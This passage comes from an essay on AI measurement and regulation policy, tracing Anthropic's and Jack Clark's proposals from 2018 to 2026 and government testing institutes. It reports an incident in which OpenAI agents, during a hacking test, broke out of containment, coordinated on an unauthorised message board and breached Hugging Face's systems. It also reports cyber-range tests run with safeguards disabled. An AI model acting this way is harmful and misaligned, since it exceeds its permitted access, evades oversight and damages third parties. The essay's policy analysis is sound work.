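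Other people were calling for a new AI agency or a pause in development. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, published on 20 April 2023, presented the company's request as a simpler step that could complement such ideas, and described good measurement as "a precursor to smart AI regulation". Clark told VentureBeat that the request "doesn't require anything too wild".

In June, Anthropic asked for something considerably wilder. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had invited comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic (2023) replied that nobody had a robust process for evaluating advanced AI. Its summary, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, includes these proposals:

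- Developers would have to disclose how they tested their models and what they found, though not always to the public.
- They would register large training runs confidentially with their own government before starting.
- Outsiders would have to try to make an advanced model misbehave, which is called red teaming, before its developer could release it.
- If a model exceeded a set level of risk and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt its deployment.

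These were departures from 2018, when Clark proposed no legal duties for developers. Registration would also have closed a gap in his 2021 plan with Whittlestone, under which officials would have learned about a model only once it was on sale. Anthropic sensibly cautioned that almost everyone good at red teaming worked for an AI company, so governments would have to develop outside testers before requiring developers to use them.

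### Clark at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 Clark told members of the UN Security Council that they "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors", according to the text he published in *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023). He asked them to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies could manufacture and sell, and that got cheaper and more capable over time. Whoever sold it, he said, would gain a great deal of political influence. He thought AI should have to pass tests, as people do before they can do many critical jobs, such as those in the emergency services.

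Clark therefore wanted governments to invest in ways of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and flaws. He said there were no agreed standards for this, so companies knew more than the governments they dealt with. He had made the same argument in 2018, but now he emphasized testing individual systems and holding their developers accountable. He warned that without the investment, the world risked regulatory capture, where rules serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Two years later, a White House adviser accused Clark's company, Anthropic, of seeking regulatory capture.

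The testing proposed in the speech would address only a small part of the problem. In a note published with the speech, Clark wrote that making AI safe might not mean much if a few companies ended up with too much power. A test can show that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't limit the wealth and influence a company gains from a safe one.

Clark came closer to addressing this in early 2024, when he testified to the House Science Committee and asked for ambitious public spending on the National AI Research Resource, the shared computers for researchers that he had supported in the Senate. That spending would at least let universities study advanced AI for themselves, although they would still be far behind the companies in building it.

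### The case for third-party testing

On 25 March 2024, Anthropic published its fullest explanation of who should test AI, *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*. The company already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it promised to test its models for dangers and release only those that passed. But it thought such policies were insufficient because each company made its own decisions. It expected the law to eventually require outside testing of widely used models.

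Anthropic suggested testing models in two stages. Developers would first run quick automated tests, set to be over-cautious so that they rarely missed a dangerous model. Experts would then examine any model the tests flagged. For example, if three out of 100 models were dangerous, the quick tests might flag those three and 17 harmless ones, so the experts would have 20 models to examine instead of 100.

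Private firms could do much of the testing, much as accountants audit company finances, and universities could do some. Government would carry out the few tests that required classified knowledge, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic also worried that tests would achieve nothing if they were easy to run but inaccurate, and would favour the richest companies if they were accurate but expensive.

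This extends the 2018 testimony, since government would be one of the testers. Anthropic had become more cautious about compulsory testing than it was in June 2023. It now wanted trial runs first and what it called the "minimal viable policy", because regulations are hard to remove once they exist.

### The submission of March 2025

The Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI plan in early 2025. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March with a ten-page submission that emphasized American "dominance". Its main request about measurement was for the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, American or foreign. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests, provide secure computers to run them on, and hire people who understood both AI and security.

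The argument for including foreign models is good. DeepSeek had just released R1 online, and Anthropic had found that the model answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking was obviously malicious. Officials would have learned nothing about R1 from a voluntary agreement with American companies.

Anthropic was cautious about proposing duties for developers. It wrote that companies like itself should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, but that the government first needed the ability to produce such evidence. It asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to disclose more, though in 2023 it had wanted to require this. The softer wording was probably tactical, since the new administration disliked regulation.

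Much of the submission was about subjects other than measurement. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and 50 gigawatts of new electrical power for AI by 2027. Anthropic, which sells AI that processes text, images, audio or video, also proposed that the government find every task in which federal employees do such processing and add AI to it.

### Data on jobs

The part of the submission closest to Clark's 2018 testimony concerned jobs. Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask people in its time-use survey how they used AI, and to ask businesses which kinds of AI they used and for which tasks. It also wanted better data on the tasks workers perform. Clark had lacked almost exactly this information when Kelly asked him how to help people likely to lose their jobs.

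Anthropic had started collecting some data of its own. On 10 February 2025 it launched the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Claude to O*NET, a government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic later reported that people used its Claude.ai website for more than 3,000 different work tasks, although the ten most common, mostly related to coding, made up 24% of the sampled conversations. In just over half of the website's conversations, people used Claude to learn, get feedback or improve a piece of work. Businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software mostly had it do the task for them.

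These figures are useful, and only an AI company could produce them, but they cover just Claude. To show how many Americans used AI at work, Anthropic (2025) had to rely on self-reports, in which 40% of employees said they did, up from 20% in 2023.

The Index also can't show what happens to workers. Suppose an insurer connects Claude to its claims system and processes 10,000 claims a day. Anthropic can see a surge in claims processing, but not whether the insurer dismissed its clerks, gave them other work or took on more customers. The government could ask the insurer in a survey. Anthropic admitted in its submission that its data and methods had limits. It could also stop publishing the Index at any time, as Amazon stopped its robot contest.

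### Disclosure by law

On 7 July 2025 Anthropic again asked for compulsory disclosure. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed requiring the largest developers to write and publish a plan for assessing and reducing the most serious risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. For each new model they would also have to publish a system card, a summary of its tests and safeguards. Lying about whether they followed their plan would be illegal.

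This proposal departs from OpenAI's 2018 testimony by putting legal duties on companies, but the duties are light because each developer would decide for itself which safeguards were good enough. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would do harm because AI testing methods go out of date within months. The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests Anthropic had a point, though the conclusion also suits its interests as a developer.

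California was already considering something similar. Its legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Anthropic had asked for changes to that bill, including less power for the state to act before harm occurred. After legislators amended it, the company concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks, but did not fully endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed its successor, SB 53, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Newsom signed SB 53 that month.

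Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did, but thought the law would still matter because competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

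That fear was reasonable, since Anthropic itself moved away from firm commitments when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. But SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes, because a company may rewrite its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The law may also exclude some of Anthropic's own models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic warned in its endorsement that a threshold of this kind could miss some powerful models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that. If he counted operations the way the law does, those models fell below the threshold.

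### The power to block a model

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing and government power to block or reverse releases. He also wrote that Anthropic had concluded in 2023 and 2024 that transparency was the right approach for the time. That account leaves out the company's June 2023 request for compulsory red teaming before release.

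The rules detailed in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Every six months, they would publish a report on the risks from all the models they offer to customers and any much riskier ones they use internally.

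Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the full risk report, have access to the company's best models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. To discourage developers from seeking out lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best at random.

Anthropic's framework is less strict than the comparison with the FAA suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but under the framework a developer could release a model without anyone's approval. The agency could act later if the developer had skipped a required step or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the company, forbid further releases until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict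 models already in use. Anthropic's 2023 proposal was stronger in this respect, because outside testing would have come before release. The new one has better penalties, which would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

Anthropic also offered legislators some optional limits on the agency's power. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk, which fits badly with Clark's argument that government should know things for itself. If officials tested a model and thought it dangerous but the evaluator disagreed, they would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access. The reason for such a limit became clear almost immediately. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates Amodei's essay to 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department used its broad discretion over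 exports against Anthropic's own models.

The framework also asks for a more practical version of the "early warning system" that Clark described to Connolly in 2018. A national AI safety institute would keep testing how good the best models were at hacking. When models crossed certain thresholds, it would issue guidance to government, developers and the operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic has now said who should be warned, but like Clark in 2018, it has not defined the thresholds that would trigger a warning.

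Amodei again asked for better government statistics on jobs, because governments can collect data that Anthropic can't. He also suggested insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if job losses prove large and permanent, long-term income support.

The Anthropic Institute, which Clark now runs as Head of Public Benefit, combines three research teams. SiliconANGLE reported that one of them, the Frontier Red Team, has used Claude to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser and tested whether the model could exploit them. Anthropic has also asked the institute to consider who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves. In 2018 Clark wanted a government agency to give warnings of that kind, but the people best placed to notice such a change currently work for the developers.

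Clark thinks slowing AI is hard because it is a "collective action problem", according to the title of an NPR interview by Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026). In such a problem, everyone might prefer to slow down, but nobody wants to be the only one who does.

### Clark's footnote and Sacks's accusation

In a footnote to his written testimony of June 2019, Clark wrote that he could be blunt because OpenAI had no commercial products to protect. This was true, although OpenAI had restructured three months earlier to attract investors. Anthropic does have products, and Clark has a large personal stake in them. After the company's stock market flotation, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) estimated his fortune at $23.3 billion. Clark has pledged 80% of his equity to charity, but he can revoke the pledge, and the rest would still be worth more than $4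 billion. By the reasoning in his own footnote, people should expect him to be less blunt now, though this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

The best-known attack on Anthropic's motives followed an essay Clark published in October 2025, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that he was deeply afraid. He recalled OpenAI's boat that went round in circles for points, and saw no real difference between it and a language model pursuing some confusing reward. He argued that people worried about jobs, children's mental health or misaligned AI should force companies to publish what they knew.

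David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on 14 October. He accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei published a statement saying that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and listed areas where Anthropic agreed with the administration.

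The exemption is slightly narrower than Amodei suggested. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold still has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. But few start-ups could afford to train one, so his answer about start-ups is mostly convincing. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic gains an advantage over its larger rivals.

The founders and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic once asked Congress for much the same thing, but the two companies have since put money into opposite sides of this dispute. Brockman backs Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

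### Who pays, who is exempt and who gains

| Request | Who pays | Who is exempt | What Anthropic gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST funding, 2023 | Taxpayers | Everyone, since testing is voluntary | Tests it would otherwise have to create |
| Federal security testing, 2025 | Mostly taxpayers | Less powerful models | Credibility, and scrutiny of foreign rivals |
| AI for federal employees, 2025 | Taxpayers | Not applicable | Sales |
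| Surveys on AI and jobs, 2025 | Taxpayers, and businesses that answer | Businesses outside the sample | Little directly |
| Transparency laws, 2025 | Large developers | Most small developers | Rivals must do what it already does |
| Evaluators and a power to block models, 2026 | Large developers, perhaps with public money | Developers below the thresholds | Rivals share the cost, but it could lose a product |

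The NIST request is a poor example of regulatory capture. It would have given Anthropic a modest subsidy, but small developers had more to gain because they could least afford their own tests. The risk of capture was greater in 2025, when Anthropic wanted NIST to write security tests "in partnership with frontier AI developers". NIST needs their expertise, but a company that helps write a test may also influence what counts as passing.

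The proposal to put AI into federal offices served Anthropic's interests most directly. It was ordinary, open lobbying for sales. Anthropic had the least to gain from job surveys, and better data might even hurt the company by showing that its products had put people out of work.

Transparency laws are a harder case. Senator Scott Wiener's office, which promoted SB 53, described it as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Such a law costs Anthropic very little, but it costs more for a rival that discloses less. It also slightly favours the biggest companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $5 billion. Still, a difference of that size is unlikely to decide who survives, and the public benefits if careless companies have to publish as much as careful ones.

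The strongest argument for Sacks's side concerns models with public weights, though his accusation was about start-ups. A developer can't recall published weights if an agency orders it to restrict a model, so the 2026 framework would make publishing a powerful model riskier. Anthropic would benefit because it mainly sells closed models. It admitted in 2024 that it was "not an impartial actor here" and wanted trusted third parties to decide which misuses were unacceptable. Someone would have to make sure that those third parties weren't simply applying Anthropic's views.

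Other parts of the framework are hard to explain as capture. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes something at least as strong as the framework, whereas a company that wanted friendly rules would normally ask for one weak federal law to replace all the state ones. Even if Congress passed such a law, obeying it would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. The framework could also lead the government to block Anthropic's own products.

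### Whether the requests are too weak

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic asks for too little. When LessWrong reposted Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations, one commenter objected that AI could cause disasters by accident. Preventing them might require companies to build different systems, not just test finished ones. If AI were a car, the commenter wrote, it would need seat belts and perhaps a speed limit.

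This is a fair criticism of most of what Anthropic has requested. A test helps only if somebody changes or withholds a model that fails it. Until June 2026, the company's main proposals, apart from its 2023 comment to the NTIA, left that decision largely to developers. Even the 2026 framework regulates the risks of finished models, not how companies train them. Anthropic could reply that nobody yet knows which training methods are safe, so a law requiring particular ones might make things worse.

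The penalties in SB 53 are also small, at most $1 million per violation. When Amodei replied to Sacks, he put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $7 billion, which is about $1 million every 75 minutes. Bad publicity and the risk of repeated fines may deter a large company more than a single fine.

One defence of Anthropic's modest requests is that it may have asked for what it could get. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while states had passed milder ones that resembled what companies already did. But a large AI company also influences what legislators think they can pass, as Anthropic did in California when it asked for a narrower SB 1047.

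A more practical weakness of the 2026 framework is that it relies on evaluators who mostly don't exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges the shortage, but would still give developers only six months after the law passes to start working with an evaluator. A rival plan from OpenAI also relies on such evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days after that plan, found that OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors its plan depended on. Anthropic is more cautious about overriding state law.

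## What governments built and whether it gave warning

Anthropic's plan still needs outside evaluators, but the American and British governments already test advanced models themselves. Neither government can make a developer hand over a model. In three of the most serious cases of 2026, a company knew about the danger before any government did.

### The white paper of September 2018

Five months after Clark testified, the subcommittee's chairman and its senior Democrat published their conclusions in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They counted only six congressional hearings on AI to date, three of them their own. They wrote that, at minimum, a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products should come before any new regulation. They thought NIST was well placed to help develop that standard, with the AI Index providing historical context. They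 also wanted a national competition like DARPA's and more research funding for NIST and six other agencies.

Much of this resembles what Clark had recommended in April, but that doesn't show he persuaded anyone. Hurd and Kelly cited OpenAI for its part in the Malicious Use report, but they didn't name Clark or credit any witness with the idea of a measurement standard. Hurd had also shown his own interest in competitions by asking Clark about one.

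Clark hoped measurement would show policymakers what was coming, whereas Hurd and Kelly made it a condition for writing rules. Agreeing on a standard can take years, so their condition could also be a reason to delay regulation. Their chief recommendation was to spend more on research, and they did not propose an early warning system, forecasts of AGI or a revival of the OTA.

Their favourite example of a competition, DARPA's desert race for driverless cars, shows how hard early warning can be. In the first year, no vehicle got further than 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, five of the 195 competing teams finished a 132-mile course. An official who had measured the technology after the first race would have had little reason to expect the second result.

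### NIST's duties under the 2020 Act

Congress gave NIST a formal role in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. NIST had to support research on measuring AI, help develop voluntary standards, and write a framework for managing AI risks within two years. The Act authorised $64 million for this work in 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, though Congress had to provide the money separately. Judging by Anthropic's 2023 request, NIST then had only about 22 people working on AI.

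The Act met part of Clark's request, but it is hard to say how much his testimony contributed. Some of the interest in NIST was already there. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Comstock and the full committee's chairman, Lamar Smith, had both announced that day's NIST bill before Brockman spoke.

In January 2023, NIST published its risk framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. It could help a hospital decide whether to buy an AI system, but it doesn't measure how fast AI is improving, which was the main thing Clark and Brockman wanted to know.

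### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

For about fifteen months, the United States went further than either man had asked. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. His administration then set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. Congress let the institute spend up to $10 million in 2024, which would pay for 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

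The institute had no power to make companies give it access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave it access before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, ending the reporting requirement. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the industry's main government contact for testing. Its job is to assess American and foreign models for national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It still relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

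The think tank CNAS (2025) judged that technical expertise was still concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". It expected voluntary sharing to become less adequate as the companies had more to lose from openness. That seems right, because a developer has the least reason to share a result when it might delay a product.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to what Clark described in 2018 than anything the US government has built. The British government gave AISI's predecessor, a taskforce, £100 million in 2023. The institute's technical team passed 30 researchers in May 2024, according to AISI, and by 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. That annual funding is roughly eight times what Congress allowed the American institute in 2024.

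Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it interprets this broadly. It tests models for dangerous abilities. To find out what people use AI agents for, it has also analysed 177,000 tools that the agents use. It has run a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common office tasks, and it gives away its testing software so others can run similar tests.

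AISI has no more legal right to see a model than CAISI does, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Voluntary access can still be very good. In November 2026, OpenAI gave the institute an unreleased model with the safeguards against hacking switched off, which no ordinary customer could have obtained. But a developer that disliked the results could withdraw, and the institute could not stop a release.

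### Which requests were met

| What Clark or Brockman wanted in 2018 | What existed by late 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agency for measuring AI | NIST works on methods and CAISI tests models | A legal duty on either to track progress across the field |
| Data on self-driving cars | Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator | A matching duty to report miles driven |
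| Data on where people use AI | Federal agencies list their AI systems, and the Census Bureau surveys businesses | Regular detail on the tasks AI performs |
| More competitions | DARPA held a contest in automated cyber defence from 2023 to 2025, and Medicare held one on fraud | Contests in every part of government |
| A revived OTA | The GAO set up a larger technology assessment team in 2019 | The office itself |
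| Forecasts of AGI | AISI publishes trends in particular abilities | An official US forecast |

The self-driving data is the most instructive case because the road safety regulator got some of the figures Clark had found missing without a new agency or a moonshot. It used its existing powers to order companies to report.

### The hardest British cyber range

AISI's strongest claim to early warning is in hacking. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

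The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, which had a weak path for the model to find, Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberate way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

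It did not last long. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

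Twelve successes out of twelve is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty. The test conditions are a bigger reason for caution. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start and that no security team was watching the network. The models' safeguards were also off. The results are therefore better evidence of what a criminal could do with a stolen or unprotected model than of what customers can do with the public one.

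OpenAI knew about the danger first. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on its own scale for hacking ability. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, also reports a sharp rise in success on the company's "hard" challenges, from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, although neither model solved any in the top category.

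Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it. It published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch and nearly three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Ministers may have heard the results before the public did. The results mostly confirmed what OpenAI had already said, but that confirmation still has some value because a company's claims about its own product are weak evidence.

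The results did give people outside OpenAI time to prepare for publicly available models with similar abilities. AISI found that recent models with public weights were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, anyone would be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability. The delay might therefore be longer, but a company that needs a year to secure its network should probably not rely on that.

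The British government's NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences, and a government team has been trying out advanced models for protecting public bodies. That team's case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, cites AISI's evaluations. Clark hoped for this connection between measurement and policy, though the policy consists of advice and better defences and places no limits on the models.

AISI's forecasts were less successful than its tests. Although it was well funded and constantly measured models' hacking ability, it was surprised by how fast that ability grew. It estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would mean a 2.8-fold rise in a year. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, or a 5.9-fold rise in a year, and newer models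 then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is a much clearer failure of warning. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 10 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

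Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that Hugging Face had used its own AI to detect and analyse it. The company also informed law enforcement, but it didn't know who was responsible.

Neither did OpenAI. Its account of the following days, in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, is rather awkward:

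- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
- On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compared notes and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

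OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI first had evidence that its agents might be behind the attack ten days after the attack began.

The federal government seems to have learned of the attack from the companies. A White House official told Reuters that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was following events (Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities.

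The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used, so better product testing would not have helped. Clark and Whittlestone's 2021 plan, which limited officials to what a customer could see, would have missed it. A duty on developers to monitor their internal models and report trouble quickly would have helped.

No federal law required such a report. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research institute IAPS, noted that officials and the public depended on voluntary disclosure. It listed basic questions for Congress to ask, such as whether OpenAI had any rules about when to tell the government. Prosecutors and regulators could pursue OpenAI afterwards under general laws, but those laws did not provide a warning system. The administration's AI Action Plan had told NIST, including CAISI, to help add AI to incident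 response standards. The subtitle of a presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026), *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space*, suggests that staff were still at an early stage two months before the attack.

The most detailed outside account was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove any non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except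 where they noted it.

This was a good investigation, and OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing it. But OpenAI invited the investigators, and they did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's handling of the incident. No public body had the role here that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash in the United States, where it can compel people to give evidence.

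The attack also exposed a danger in Clark's proposal that he did not discuss in 2018, because it began during a test meant to show how dangerous the models were. AISI disclosed a smaller incident of the same kind, involving Claude Mythos 5, and has since tightened its security. A government that tests hacking ability needs very secure computers to do it on, which makes an early warning system considerably more expensive.

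### The weaknesses in cryptography

In the third case, the companies told the government before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

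The government could act on this warning because a replacement was ready. NIST had published new encryption standards in August 2024, after an open competition that began in 2016, because it expected quantum computers to break older methods one day. The new standards use different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect them. Officials could therefore tell organisations to switch sooner, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. NIST's work met the need even though it had prepared for a different threat, which supports what Clark told Beyer in 2019 about building institutions before a danger arrives.

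But the public warning was confusing. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

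Nobody outside a small circle can judge how early the warning was, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also haven't named the algorithms or said in their joint statement whether the weaknesses affect, for example, Bitcoin, which uses a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that an owner approved a payment. They have good reason for secrecy, since details would help attackers before defenders had switched. Even so, the government depended on two companies choosing to tell it. A less scrupulous developer could have kept the same discovery secret or sold it.

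### Access before release, under a secret framework

The United States now has a system meant to give officials an earlier look at new models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. The framework may not be fully voluntary in practice, however, because the Commerce Department's export control order against Anthropic that month had shown companies how the government could act against them if it was displeased.

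Thirty days is enough to run a test that already exists. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November, but it had already spent five months building the range. If a new model has a dangerous ability that nobody has prepared a test for, a month probably won't be enough to build and run one.

The framework's timing is also wrong for two of the three cases. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so there was no release date to count back from. The cryptographic weaknesses also came from unreleased models, and the companies reported them without waiting for a launch. The order assumes that the danger comes with a product release, and only the Astra models fit that assumption.

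The framework is difficult to assess further because the administration has kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House showed the final version to selected companies at a meeting in early August but did not let them copy or photograph it, so they are largely working from memory. The final version contained no process for publicly reporting incidents. People who had seen it still did not know who in government would review the models or exactly which models it covered. One of them summed up its definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

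Clark wanted measurement to inform citizens as well as policymakers, but Washington has moved toward telling the public less. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed test of a model's skill with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. That does not explain why the public can't know which models the government examines or who examines them. Britain's AISI publishes the design, costs and weaknesses of tests on a subject nearly as sensitive, and this does not seem to have made the country less safe.

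Secrecy also weakens the policy. If a developer releases a model after the 30 days, outsiders can't tell whether officials found nothing, found something and failed to persuade the company, or never looked. Congress would again have to rely on the word of witnesses, now from the government as well as companies.

### Whether measurement brought governments together

Among allies, Brockman was largely right that measurement teams would start to work together across borders. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Since then the British institute has made agreements with several other countries, including Germany in June 2026. Ten members, including the European Union, formed a network of such institutes in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has run joint tests of AI agents, and it met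 in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods.

Politicians began the cooperation, not technical staff as he had expected. They announced both the British and American institutes around a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the joint tests came later. The US government briefed Britain's cyber agency after the cryptographic discovery, and the agency confirmed that the weaknesses were real, but the two countries have exchanged intelligence of that kind since the 1940s.

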